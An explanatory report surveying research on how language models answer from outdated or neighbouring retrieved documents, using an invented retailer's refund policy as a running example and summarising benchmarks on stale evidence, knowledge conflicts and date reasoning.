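# How language models take outdated or neighbouring text as evidence for their answers

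## What does it mean for a model to use text as evidence?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It can answer a question from its parametric memory, the information stored in its numerical weights during training. It can also answer from its context, all the text it receives when it answers: the question, any instructions, documents, stored notes and the output of tools. Widely used systems now combine the two, so many of their answers depend on pages that other people wrote for other purposes.

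Some of those pages are out of date, and others describe a closely related case correctly. Language models still often take their answers from such pages, sometimes on questions they answer correctly without them.

This report uses an invented example throughout. A customer asks an assistant how many days Tarnwell, which sells camping equipment, allowed for refunds on purchases made in 2025. The right answer, from the firm's 2025 policy, is 30 days. Tarnwell's 2023 policy page is still online and gives 60 days, which was correct then, so it is outdated evidence. A subsidiary, Tarnwell Outlet, has its own 14-day limit, and its policy page is neighbouring evidence for the customer's question. Somebody has also forged a Tarnwell page that gives a limit of 90 days.

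### Why following the page is usually right

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the standard way of giving a model documents. A system searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. A search agent does this over several steps, searching, opening pages and reading before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and showed that its answers depend on the documents it retrieves. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, using a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. With the matching copy, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. It named only 4% of the 2018 leaders with the 2016 copy, and 12% of the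 2016 leaders with the 2018 copy.

Nobody retrained the model between these runs, so Lewis and colleagues concluded that replacing the collection was enough to update the answers. The 4% result also shows that a system gives old answers when it relies on an old collection.

A model's own memory also goes out of date, and the model cannot update it by itself. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, give the example of the claim that Argentina's men are football world champions, which was true from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A prompt that reports that final should override the model's memory. A model whose training ended in 2024 is in the same position with Tarnwell. At best it remembers the 60-day figure, and it can get the 30-day figure only from the 2025 page.

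Models generally follow a supplied text when it contradicts their own answer. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) collected questions that three open models got wrong unaided, then supplied a real passage containing the right answer. The models kept their original wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. In the two models with published averages, about a fifth of the answers changed to a new error. Because the passage always contained the right answer, the experiment does not show what these models do with a passage they should not follow. Fouilhé and colleagues add that nobody wants a model to follow context that carries false information from a prompt injection, an attack that plants text in the model's input.

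### How similarity search ranks passages

The pages that reach the model depend on the search step. In the system of Lewis and colleagues it worked as follows. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A neural network, the document encoder, turned each chunk *z* into a vector, a long list of numbers **d**(*z*), and a second encoder turned the question *x* into a vector **q**(*x*) of the same length. The system then scored each chunk by the inner product of the two vectors: it multiplied the numbers position by position and added up the results. In the authors' notation,

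p(*z* | *x*) ∝ exp( **d**(*z*) · **q**(*x*) ),

so a chunk whose vector lies in much the same direction as the question's gets a high score. The five or ten best chunks went to the model. An older family of methods, of which BM25 is the best known, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question.

Neither kind of score includes a term for the period or case that a passage covers. A year in the text affects the vector only as part of the wording. Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPS*, describe the result as retrieval that matches well on topic and poorly on time. Their example is the question of who was Director-General of the World Health Organization between 2006 and 2017. A passage about a tenure outside those years is just as topical as the right one, so a retriever that scores only topic cannot separate them. The four Tarnwell pages are even harder to separate, since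 the 2023 and 2025 policies might differ only in the year and one number.

Several measurements support this. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), a proposal for storing changing facts, gives the example of a port number that changes from 8000 to 8080. It reports that, on average, a contradicting new version of a fact was closer to the original than a rephrasing was, because swapping one value is a smaller edit than rewording a sentence. No similarity threshold gave a precision above 0.67, so even the best one would be wrong in about a third of the cases it flagged. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested similarity search on ten groups of four documents, with near-identical wording but different values within each group. The search put the right document first 20% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random within the right group.

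*StaleBench* (2026), a test of stored notes, explains why current and outdated versions are ordered almost at random. A question about a current value names the thing but not its value, because the value is what the user wants to find out. Every stored version matches that name equally well, so noise determines which comes first. The current version came first in 46.4% of cases, close to what random choice would give, and its odds worsen with each further change because old versions accumulate.

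Sometimes a search misses a correction because it shares too few words with the question. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes a question about a software vulnerability whose answer depends on a later release note. The note mentions a "release" and a fix in a numbered version, but has little vocabulary in common with the question. It ranked 420th among 2,300 documents, and a typical system passes on only the top handful. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, *Facts as First Class Objects* and *Controlling Authority Retrieval* all argue for replacing plain similarity search, and they use cases where it does badly. The rates they report therefore describe difficult collections, not ordinary search traffic.

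### Relevant, true, applicable

A passage is relevant if it concerns the topic of the question. It is true if its content was correct for the case and the time it describes. It is applicable if it holds for this question, this case and this date. The Tarnwell pages compare as follows:

| Page | Refund period | Relevant? | True? | Applicable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnwell policy, 2025 | 30 days | yes | yes | yes |
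| Tarnwell policy, 2023 | 60 days | yes | yes, for 2023 | no |
| Tarnwell Outlet policy, 2025 | 14 days | yes | yes, for the subsidiary | no |
| Forged page | 90 days | yes | no | no |

Similarity search tests only for relevance, and all four pages pass. A filter for unreliable sources or false claims might remove the forgery, but neither the 2023 page nor the Outlet page fits those criteria, since both are genuine and accurate about their own subject. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes neighbouring evidence harder to exclude than misinformation. In its example, a search agent is asked for the official winner of the Best Picture award and answers with the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. The page about the mistaken announcement is factual, but it answers a different question.

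Whether a passage applies thus depends on both the passage and the question. Ahmed, Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, state this formally for dates. Each document has a period *I* during which its recommendation is valid, and it applies to a question about time *t* if *t* falls within *I*. The same 2023 Tarnwell page is therefore the right evidence for somebody who bought a tent in 2023 but the wrong evidence for the customer in the example.

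A cited text can fail to support a claim for reasons other than its date or identity. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports written by AI systems, includes a report on whether a spouse can revoke a gift of real estate in a divorce agreement. The report claimed that such gifts are exempt from the ordinary right of revocation, and cited Article 186 of the Contract Law. That article exists, but it sets out the ordinary right of revocation and a few exceptions, which do not include gifts in divorce agreements. A checker that only verified that the article exists would have accepted the citation.

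### Three kinds of conflict

Researchers usually study these problems as knowledge conflicts. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. In a context-memory conflict, a document contradicts what the model learned in training, as when a model that has learned Tarnwell's 30-day rule receives the 60-day page. In an inter-context conflict, the passages contradict one another, for instance because the search returned both policies. An intra-memory conflict lies within the model, whose training data contained both figures and whose answer changes with the phrasing of the question. This last kind has received little attention, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies of it.

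Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues helped establish the study of context-memory conflict with *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They replaced the answer in a passage with another name. In one example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war in 1917. They were concerned that their models often ignored the passage and gave the memorised answer, which is the opposite of relying too much on the text. Later experiments produced conflicting results on how common this is.

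Passages on the web often disagree. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, put 1,510 unambiguous factual questions to Google and had annotators read up to ten results for each. About a quarter of the questions led to more than one answer. This figure is approximate because only one annotator judged each question, and agreement with an expert check was only moderate. The study also defined conflict broadly, counting two results as conflicting if a reader would take different answers from them. Tarnwell's policy and the Outlet's could conflict by that definition, although both are true. To pick the right answer, the annotators mostly went with the majority of the results, and fewer went by publication date.

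None of these labels determines whether a model should follow the context or its memory. It should follow the context if the page is Tarnwell's 2025 policy, but not if the page is the 2023 policy. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that blindly following the context can be particularly harmful when a model's task is to evaluate other text. A model can also make an error when the context and its memory don't conflict. If it has never encountered Tarnwell, nothing in its memory contradicts the 60-day page, and it repeats the figure.

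### Measuring the effect of a document

Experiments in this field share a basic design. Researchers ask a model a question without a document, ask it again with the document, and compare the answers. They report the comparison in different ways, so their percentages are not interchangeable.

Suppose we ask a model 100 questions like the Tarnwell one, with and without a single outdated page for each. Without the pages, it answers 80 correctly. With them, it gets 24 of those 80 wrong, giving the page's value for 18 and some other wrong answer for 6. Of the 20 questions it missed without the pages, it now answers 5 correctly, perhaps because an old page mentions a planned change, and gives the page's value for 8.

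Across the 100 pairs of answers, accuracy fell 19 points, from 80% to 61% (56 answers stayed right and 5 became right). The overturn rate is the share of initially correct answers that the document made wrong, which is 24 out of 80, or 30%. Adoption is the share of all answers that give the document's value. It is 26%, made up of 18 answers to questions the model first had right and 8 to questions it first had wrong. Counted only among the questions the model first had right, adoption is 18 out of 80, or 22.5%.

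Published papers differ in which of these measures they report. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy before and after, adoption over all questions, and adoption split by whether the agent was initially right. Ahmed and colleagues report the overturn rate and call it poisoning. Their formula counts any answer other than the current one, so it would also count a refusal to choose. Longpre and colleagues also keep only questions that the model first got right, but they compute a memorisation ratio, which is the number of original answers divided by the number of original and substitute answers combined. For the invented numbers, that is 56 out of 74, or about 76%.

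Accuracy can rise even when a model sometimes adopts the answer in neighbouring evidence, so measuring only accuracy can miss this error. In one of the twelve pairings of model and benchmark that Zhang and colleagues tested, neighbouring evidence raised accuracy from 43.0% to 52.3% because it sometimes supplied a useful clue, but the agent still adopted the neighbouring answer in 5.0% of runs.

The overturn rate separates harm done by the document from what the model already didn't know. However, it leaves out every question the model could not answer unaided, which is where people most need retrieval. It also covers only the questions each model first answered correctly, so two models' rates may be based on different questions. Finally, some answers would have changed without a document, because models vary from run to run. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one agent's accuracy had a standard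 deviation of 6.6 points over three runs without added evidence.

A low overturn rate is also not good by itself, because a model that ignored every document would score zero and would miss Tarnwell's 2025 policy. The test therefore also needs a run in which the document is current and the model should follow it. When Ahmed and colleagues gave models matched up-to-date documents, the models followed them in 97% to 100% of trials.

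## How often does an outdated document overturn a correct answer?

Ahmed and colleagues found that one outdated document can overturn from less than a sixth to about nine tenths of a model's correct answers. The rate depends on the model, the subject and, most of all, the wording of the prompt.

The benchmark contains 317 reversals, which are cases where a newer official rule or recommendation has replaced an older one. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. Each item has a question, the current answer, the superseded answer, one document supporting each answer, and the web address of an official source. For law, software and platform policy, the authors archived two snapshots per item. In medicine, their automatic capture worked for only 39 of the 87 source pages because the other sites blocked it or were unavailable.

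Each document the models receive is a single line with a year and a recommendation, far shorter than those sources. For Tarnwell, it would read "Retrieved documentation from 2023: accept refunds within 60 days." A real policy page has a title, a publisher and perhaps a notice that a newer version exists, any of which could make a model more or less likely to follow it. The benchmark therefore measures the effect of a dated claim without these details.

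The overturn rate counts only the questions that a model first answers correctly, so the set of questions differs between models. In medicine, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, first answered 51 of the 87 questions correctly, while OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5 answered 83 correctly. At least 32 of the questions counted in GPT-5.5's rate are therefore not counted in Qwen's.

Another model, GPT-4o, labels each answer as current, superseded or unclear. To check its labels, two doctoral students labelled 200 answers themselves, agreeing with each other on 76%. After a further round settled their disagreements, GPT-4o's labels matched the final ones on 185 answers. Of its 15 errors, nine labelled a superseded or unclear answer as current, and only two labelled a current answer as superseded or unclear. The reported overturn rates are therefore probably slightly too low.

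### The heading and the instruction

A model might trust an outdated document more than it should if the heading falsely calls the document "most current" or if the prompt includes an instruction to follow it. Ahmed and colleagues tested these two features separately and together on medical questions, using two small open models from 2024, Qwen 2.5 7B (7 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion). The table shows the share of correct answers that the outdated document overturned.

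| Heading | Model | No instruction | Told to follow the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, with the year | Qwen 7B | 37% | 75% |
| Neutral, with the year | Llama 8B | 30% | 66% |
| "Most current", with the year | Qwen 7B | 61% | 76% |
| "Most current", with the year | Llama 8B | 34% | 66% |

The neutral heading without an instruction is the test condition closest to a model finding an old page. In that condition, the outdated document overturned 19 of Qwen's 51 correct answers and 16 of Llama's 53. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 25% to 51% for Qwen and 20% to 44% for Llama.

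Instructing the model to follow the documentation if it conflicted with prior knowledge had a large effect. Under the neutral heading, the instruction overturned another 19 answers in each model and restored none. Without the instruction, the "most current" heading raised Qwen's overturn rate substantially, but Llama's small rise could be chance. With the instruction, the heading made no detectable difference to either model.

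A model that repeats the old recommendation under this instruction is doing what the prompt asked. The 75% and 66% therefore partly measure how often the models follow the instruction, and the 37% and 30% are better estimates of how often they misjudge a document without it. The higher rates still matter to anyone who writes such an instruction. Tarnwell, for example, might forget that the 2023 policy is still in the collection and tell its assistant to prefer company documents over its own memory.

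When a correct answer was overturned, the model usually adopted the old recommendation. Under the neutral heading with the instruction, Llama gave the old recommendation in 32 of its 35 failures, and the other three answers were unclear. Qwen did so in 33 of the 36 failures that were classified in the same way. Excluding unclear answers made little difference to the measured effect of the instruction.

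It is unclear whether training models to follow instructions creates this weakness. The paper compares instruction-trained models with their base versions, which have not had that training, but the results were inconsistent between the two model families, and the paper draws no conclusion from them.

### Rates by subject and model

The 37% and 30% figures come from medicine alone. Ahmed and colleagues also tested the two small models on the other subjects with the neutral prompt. They tested those models and two larger ones with an instructed prompt, which combined the "most current" heading with the order to follow the document.

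| Subject | Qwen 7B, neutral | Qwen 7B, instructed | Llama 8B, neutral | Llama 8B, instructed | Qwen 72B, instructed | Llama 70B, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 36% | 76% | 30% | 66% | 85% | 91% |
| Law | 44% | 62% | 17% | 20% | 61% | 35% |
| Software | 29% | 35% | 16% | 29% | 25% | 17% |
| Platform policy | 41% | 54% | 15% | 42% | 41% | 41% |

Each rate is based on 37 to 75 questions. Qwen's neutral rate in medicine is one percentage point lower here than in the previous test because the set of eligible questions differs by one question. Across the four subjects, the outdated document overturned 37% of Qwen 7B's correct answers under the neutral prompt, but only 20% of Llama 8B's. Llama's rate outside medicine was 16%, about half its rate in medicine.

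The paper's overall range of 17% to 91% comes entirely from the columns where the prompt included the instruction. It doesn't establish the range for ordinary retrieval, where a prompt may not include that instruction. The effect of the instruction also varied by subject. When both conditions used the "most current" heading, adding the instruction raised the rate in all eight pairings of a small model with a subject, but only three of the increases were statistically clear on their own.

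Larger models did not consistently keep more of their correct answers. In medicine they lost more than the small models did, and in law Llama 70B lost more than Llama 8B. In software, both large models did better. All of these comparisons use the instructed prompt, so a large model that lost more answers may have followed instructions better rather than shown poorer judgement.

GPT-5.5 (April 2026 version), the newest model in the study, answered at least 92% of the questions in every subject correctly without a document. Even so, the outdated line overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%), compared with 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The appendix with these counts does not specify the prompt, but the study's standard test prompt includes an instruction to follow the document. The 89% was therefore probably measured with that instruction and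 should not be compared with the 37% and 30% measured with a neutral prompt.

### Current documents and recent changes

The same instructed prompt works well when the document is current. Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models the current line for all 87 medical questions, and no correct answer became wrong. The models also corrected nearly all the answers they had missed. Llama 70B answered 64 questions correctly unaided and all 87 with the current lines, while the outdated lines overturned 58 of those 64 correct answers.

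This comparison shows that the models responded to the content of the added line and were not simply disrupted by extra text in the prompt. However, the prompt told the models to follow the document in both cases, so their high uptake of current lines also partly reflects that instruction. The year on the line did little to keep the models from being misled. Most answers stayed the same when only the date in the question changed.

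Models are also less reliable on recent changes even when they are given no documents. Twelve models answered questions without documents about the 87 recent medical reversals and 33 settled ones, which took place years before the release of the open models tested. Accuracy was between 88% and 100% on the settled reversals, but ranged from 61% for Qwen 7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3 on the recent ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% on the settled set and 87% on the recent set. The gap was statistically significant in ten of the twelve models. MedGemma 27B, a model specialised for medicine, scored 76% on the recent set, the same as the general-purpose GPT-4o.

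The two sets contain different questions, so the recent ones may be harder. Other work suggests the same conclusion, however. *EvoWiki* (2025) sorts facts into stable, evolved and uncharted, and reports that models often give outdated or incorrect answers about evolved facts. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, built two sets of medical questions to study the outdated knowledge that models memorise. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* tested seven models on 4,290 scenarios drawn from clinical guidelines, and found that the models had significant difficulty rejecting incorrect recommendations.

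Models get more questions about recent changes wrong without a document, so the overturn rate excludes more of those questions. For Qwen 7B, it excludes 36 of the 87 medical questions.

### When the search returns old and current passages

A search will often return both versions of a fact. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, studied this with 96,124 questions built from changes to Wikipedia between June and November 2024. They used the following procedure:

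1. They compared monthly copies of each article and extracted the sentences that had changed, about 3.7 million pairs in all.
2. Simple rules removed spelling corrections, common rewordings and similar edits, which made up about three quarters of the pairs.
3. A small language model, trained on some 2,000 pairs that people had labelled, removed most of the remaining edits that did not change a fact.
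4. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a question for each remaining pair, with an old answer and a new one, and a language model then checked the result.

One question is who currently holds the office of Master of the Horse in the British royal household. The June copy of the article names Lord de Mauley and the July copy names Lord Ashton of Hyde. People checked 500 of the finished questions and found at least 98% acceptable on each criterion. Some are still odd, such as one about the latest match included in a page's statistics for the Jamaican football team. Its answer changes whenever somebody updates the page.

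The prompt in HoH discourages the model from relying on the old passage, whereas the instructed prompt of Ahmed and colleagues encourages it. The HoH prompt gives today's date and the date each page last changed, and tells the model to give an up-to-date answer or reply "Unsure" if it is not sure. Ouyang and colleagues tested three open models on 10,000 questions and sorted the answers into correct, unsure and harmful (any wrong or misleading answer). The table gives the percentage of each, in that order. Each condition with passages also includes one distractor, a passage on a similar topic that does not contain the answer.

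| Passages supplied | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 93 / 3 / 4 | 90 / 5 / 5 | 80 / 17 / 4 |
| Current and outdated | 81 / 5 / 14 | 67 / 14 / 19 | 54 / 26 / 20 |
| Outdated | 12 / 5 / 83 | 11 / 9 / 80 | 8 / 21 / 71 |
| None | 9 / 62 / 29 | 4 / 81 / 15 | 1 / 97 / 2 |

The models mostly declined to answer when they were given no passages. Giving them only an outdated passage hardly increased the share of correct answers, and they answered wrongly in 71% to 83% of cases. Ouyang and colleagues found the same pattern when a search system chose the passages, with more wrong answers when it found only outdated ones than when it found nothing relevant.

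These figures don't measure how often an outdated passage overturns a correct answer, because even Llama 70B knew only 9% of the answers unaided. That is expected, since Meta says the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the questions concern later edits. The outdated passage mostly turned an admission of uncertainty into a wrong answer. Some of these errors were unavoidable. A person who had only the June article would also name Lord de Mauley, because nothing in it shows that he has a successor.

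The condition with both passages is a fairer test, because the model is given the right answer and the dates it needs to choose it. Adding the outdated passage still cut the share of correct answers by 12 points in Llama 70B and by 23 to 25 points in the smaller models. Distractors had a much smaller effect. With the current passage present and no outdated one, raising the number of distractors from one to six lowered the share by less than a point in Llama 70B and by about five points in Qwen 7B. GPT-4o, tested on 1,000 of the questions, had similar results to Llama 70B. Its share of correct answers fell from 94% to 78% when the outdated passage was added to the current one.

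The order of the passages also affected the models' answers, although it doesn't indicate which passage is current. With one newer passage, one older passage and no distractor, Llama 70B was correct 90% of the time when the newer passage came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen 7B showed the opposite pattern, with 42% correct when the newer passage came first and 70% when it came last. The dates were the same in both orders, so the models did not rely on dates alone.

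How often a model faces this choice depends on the search. Ouyang and colleagues built a search engine over old and current copies of the articles. When it did not favour newer pages, its first five results included an outdated copy for 88% of questions and a current copy for 87%. Their complete system, which favoured newer pages, still answered 13% to 17% of questions wrongly, depending on the model. Ouyang and colleagues point out that most of their outdated pages are earlier versions of the same article, and so resemble the current one more closely than old pages on the open web would.

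HoH shows that the failure occurred even when the prompt included dates and asked for current information. However, all its models date from 2024 and are several generations behind those in use in late 2026, so its percentages may not hold for newer systems. GPT-5.5's results in the stale-document benchmark are more recent evidence that stronger models can still fail, although that test gave the model only the outdated line and probably told the model to follow it.

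## Can a model tell that a document no longer applies?

A document's date shows when it was written, but not when its content stopped being correct, which usually depends on a later event. Ahmed and colleagues use a US Supreme Court reversal as an example. Under the Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, American courts generally accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, until the Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

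Suppose a user asks whether a court should accept an agency's reasonable reading of a statute, and a search returns a 2015 legal guide that explains the doctrine. The guide supports the right answer about the law as of 2023 but the wrong one about the law as of 2025. Its date doesn't show whether it still applies, and its text cannot mention that the law changed in 2024.

A document's age doesn't reliably show whether it still applies. A guide from early 2024 would have gone out of date within months, while many much older decisions are still good law. To judge whether the guide applies, a model needs to know when the doctrine ended, from memory or from another text, and compare that date with the one in the question.

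Always preferring the newest rule also leads to errors. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, give the example of a German police officer who orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver on March 3, 2017, although a judge is available to decide. The order is unlawful because the rule that now lets German police order such tests themselves only took effect on August 24, 2017. In their tests on 312 questions about German statutes, web search helped inconsistently and tended to favour newer law on questions about past events.

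The same distinction matters when judging old answers. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) reports that a third of the published legal answers it examined cite a law that is no longer in force. It separates the answers whose law was still in force at publication from those that relied on a lapsed law from the start.

### The same document at two dates

When a test compares an outdated document with a current one, the documents differ in what they recommend as well as in whether they still apply. Ahmed and colleagues avoided this by using the same document in both conditions. They tested 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old recommendation ended. Each model saw the historical document twice, once with an evaluation date before the recommendation ended and once with a date after. The question, instructions and two possible answers stayed the same. The model had to judge whether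 the evidence applied and choose between the old answer and the current one.

The authors measure the result with an applicability gap:

*G* = *R*(valid) − *R*(superseded),

where *R* is the share of questions on which the model chooses the old answer. If a model chose the old answer 45 times out of 50 while the document was valid and 39 times after it had lapsed, its gap would be 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12. A perfect model would have a gap of 1. A model that always followed the document would score zero, as would one that always rejected it.

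In one version of the prompt, the models received only the dates. Two other versions also stated when the evidence stopped applying, in a sentence or in a small table. These are the gaps without any instruction to follow the document:

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
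| Llama 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen 72B switched from the old answer to the current one on 6 of the 50 reversals, and Llama 70B on 7. When the prompt stated the end date, Qwen switched on all 50 with either the sentence or the table, while Llama switched on 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table. The small models improved much less and often still failed to switch.

### Swapping the date inside the model

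Ahmed and colleagues then used activation patching to study how the evaluation date affects the answer inside the two large models. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer it has a vector, or internal state, for each piece of the text. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy the state at one position from the first run into the second, and see whether the output changes.

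Here the two prompts differed only in the evaluation date. The model's preference for the old answer over the current one was measured in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A shift of one logit multiplies the odds between two answers by about 2.7.

Copying the model's internal state at the evaluation date from the "still valid" prompt into the "already superseded" prompt moved its preference towards the old answer by 23.08 logits in Qwen 72B and 7.82 in Llama 70B. Even the smaller shift multiplies the odds of the old answer by about 2,500. The reverse swap had a comparable effect in the other direction. In a control test, swapping the state at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, moved the preference by only 0.04 and 0.03 logits.

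These swaps took place at layer 0, before the model had done much processing, so they were close to retyping the date in the prompt. Actually changing the date moved the preference by 23.07 and 7.78 logits, almost exactly as much as the swaps did. The large effects therefore confirm that the evaluation date drives the answer on these items, but they do not show where or how the model uses the date.

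Tracing the effect through later layers is more informative. In Llama, the date's influence on the final position, where the model produces its answer, was 1.21 logits at layer 31 and reached 75% of the full effect by layer 39. In Qwen, the influence became clear at layer 55 and reached 80% of the full effect by layer 63. At first it came mainly through attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions in the text.

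The attention heads that contributed most on ten items, ten in Qwen and fifteen in Llama, were then tested on ten other items. Eight of Qwen's heads and seven of Llama's still had a statistically significant effect. The selected heads also contributed when the models compared ordinary dates or checked a number against a threshold. In Llama's layer 39, they accounted for 35% to 39% of the total effect in each of the three tasks. The models therefore seem to judge validity partly with a general ability to compare values.

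This analysis used 20 items per model, which is enough to show a causal effect this large and consistent. However, it included only items on which the model already preferred the right answer at both dates. The results therefore describe how the models succeed but can't explain why they usually fail to switch when given only dates. The models also had to choose between two answers, so the results may not carry over to free writing or to a working retrieval system.

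### Finding the end date in another text

A newer document can supply the missing date. If a search returns both of Tarnwell's policies, the 2025 page shows that the 2023 limit no longer applied in 2025. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether models can work this out, using 48 internet technical standards that newer ones had replaced. Four models checked answers that each cited one standard as the right one on a given date. The models saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new standards, with any sentence that mentioned the replacement removed from the summaries.

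When the answer cited a replaced standard, GPT-5.5 caught the error in 46 of the 48 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43, Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 and the smaller Gemma 4 26B in 31. The models also saw the same answers with the question dated before the replacement existed, which made the answers correct. Claude made three mistaken objections about validity, and the other models made none. These newer models did respond to the date when they could see the replacement standard.

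The models may have relied partly on how similar the two texts looked. In a separate set of 48 standards that newer ones had amended but not replaced, each model wrongly reported six to nine as replaced. All of these errors involved pairs with nearly identical titles.

Shah and colleagues also added a line from an official-looking record of replacements. When the record was correct, the models caught nearly every error. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as "in force". On those 24, the number of errors caught fell from 23 to 1 for Gemini, from 23 to 9 for GPT-5.5, from 17 to 9 for Claude and from 13 to 0 for Gemma. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not reverse the drop. A gap in the record often outweighed what the models could infer from the texts.

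Inferring which version of a rule applies is harder when the rule has changed several times. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 644 Bangladeshi customs documents, whose amendments state what they replace and from what date. With the right documents in the prompt, the models correctly answered 74% to 88% of questions about a single document. They correctly answered 52% to 75% of questions about which of several successive values was in force on a given date, and 36% to 68% when the question gave the date indirectly, such as "three years later".

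Another 116 questions had an introduction that stated the wrong version of the rule. No model scored above 28% on these, even with the correct documents in the prompt. Answers with a wrong or missing date don't get full credit, so models may have failed some of these questions without adopting the wrong version.

### Overruled precedents

In American law, the evidence that a decision no longer holds may be a few lines in a long later opinion. Earlier benchmarks tested parts of the task of finding those lines. *LegalBench* (2023) tested whether models could tell if a short excerpt overruled an earlier decision. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) gave models the name and citation of an overruled case and tested whether they could state the year the Supreme Court overruled it.

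In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested five models on 236 pairs, each consisting of a Supreme Court decision and the case or cases it explicitly overruled. They gave the models the full text of the later decision, with a median length of about 17,600 words, and asked what it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named every overruled case correctly for 73% of the decisions and GPT-5 for 71%. The other three models did so for between 1% and 33%.

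The models were then given the names of both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The right answer was always yes. GPT-5 was correct 75% of the time and answered no 55 times, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct 42% of the time and answered "unknown" 131 times. When the question was reversed to ask whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models correctly answered no every time.

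Zhang, Savelka and Ashley conclude that the models rely on shallow rules of thumb. But the reversed question can be answered from the years alone, so the results also support a narrower reading, that the two models compared dates reliably but often failed to find or confirm the relationship in the text. GPT-5 also did much worse on older law. It identified the overruled cases for 82% of the decisions made since 1954 but only 35% of those from 1810 to 1881, though there were just 17 decisions from that earlier period. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

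### Facts that change and facts that don't

Even when a document gives no end date, a model could consider how likely its facts are to have changed. Refund limits change often, so there is reason to doubt a two-year-old policy page. A person's place of birth does not change, so a new page that contradicts a known birthplace is probably wrong.

In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) studied whether models use this difference. They used Wikidata, a public database, to find 2,380 facts that changed in 2025, and added a similar number of stable facts. For example, the baseball player Juan Soto's team changed when he joined the New York Mets, while his birthplace, Santo Domingo, is a stable fact. A model should accept a passage that says he plays for the Mets, but reject one that says he was born in Havana.

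Six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, mostly followed the passage whether it was right or wrong. When it gave the new value of a changed fact, they answered correctly in 52% to 83% of cases. When it gave a false value for a stable fact, they adopted that value in 58% to 94% of cases. The models did not know many of the stable facts to begin with, which explains some of these errors. However, knowing the answer reportedly had little effect on whether a model accepted the passage.

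The models' written reasoning suggests where the process fails. In 79% of sampled cases where a false passage contradicted a stable fact, the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, addressed whether the fact could change. It used that judgment to resolve the conflict in only 3.5%. The smaller Qwen-3-8B often failed at an earlier step. Its reasoning identified a conflict in 17% of cases, although the sample was chosen so that it could answer half the questions without the passage. Another model classified these reasoning texts, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

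Wallat and colleagues also told the models to consider whether the answer would change over time. With this prompt, GPT-OSS-120B gave the correct new answer to 74.5% of the questions about changed facts, up from 63.7%. But it still adopted false values for stable facts almost as often as before (57.5%, down from 57.8%).

Stating a passage's date in the prompt did not reliably help. When the prompt said the passage was from 2025, after the model's training data ended, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about whether the fact could change in 20% of cases where the fact had changed. Without the date, it did so in 28%.

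### Labelling a document superseded and following it anyway

A model may correctly label a document as outdated and still answer from it. Ahmed and colleagues showed Qwen 7B and Llama 8B the old and the new recommendation from each of their 87 medical reversals, one at a time. They gave the document's date and the evaluation date and asked whether the recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, yet it abandoned about two thirds of its correct answers in the earlier test that told it to follow the document.

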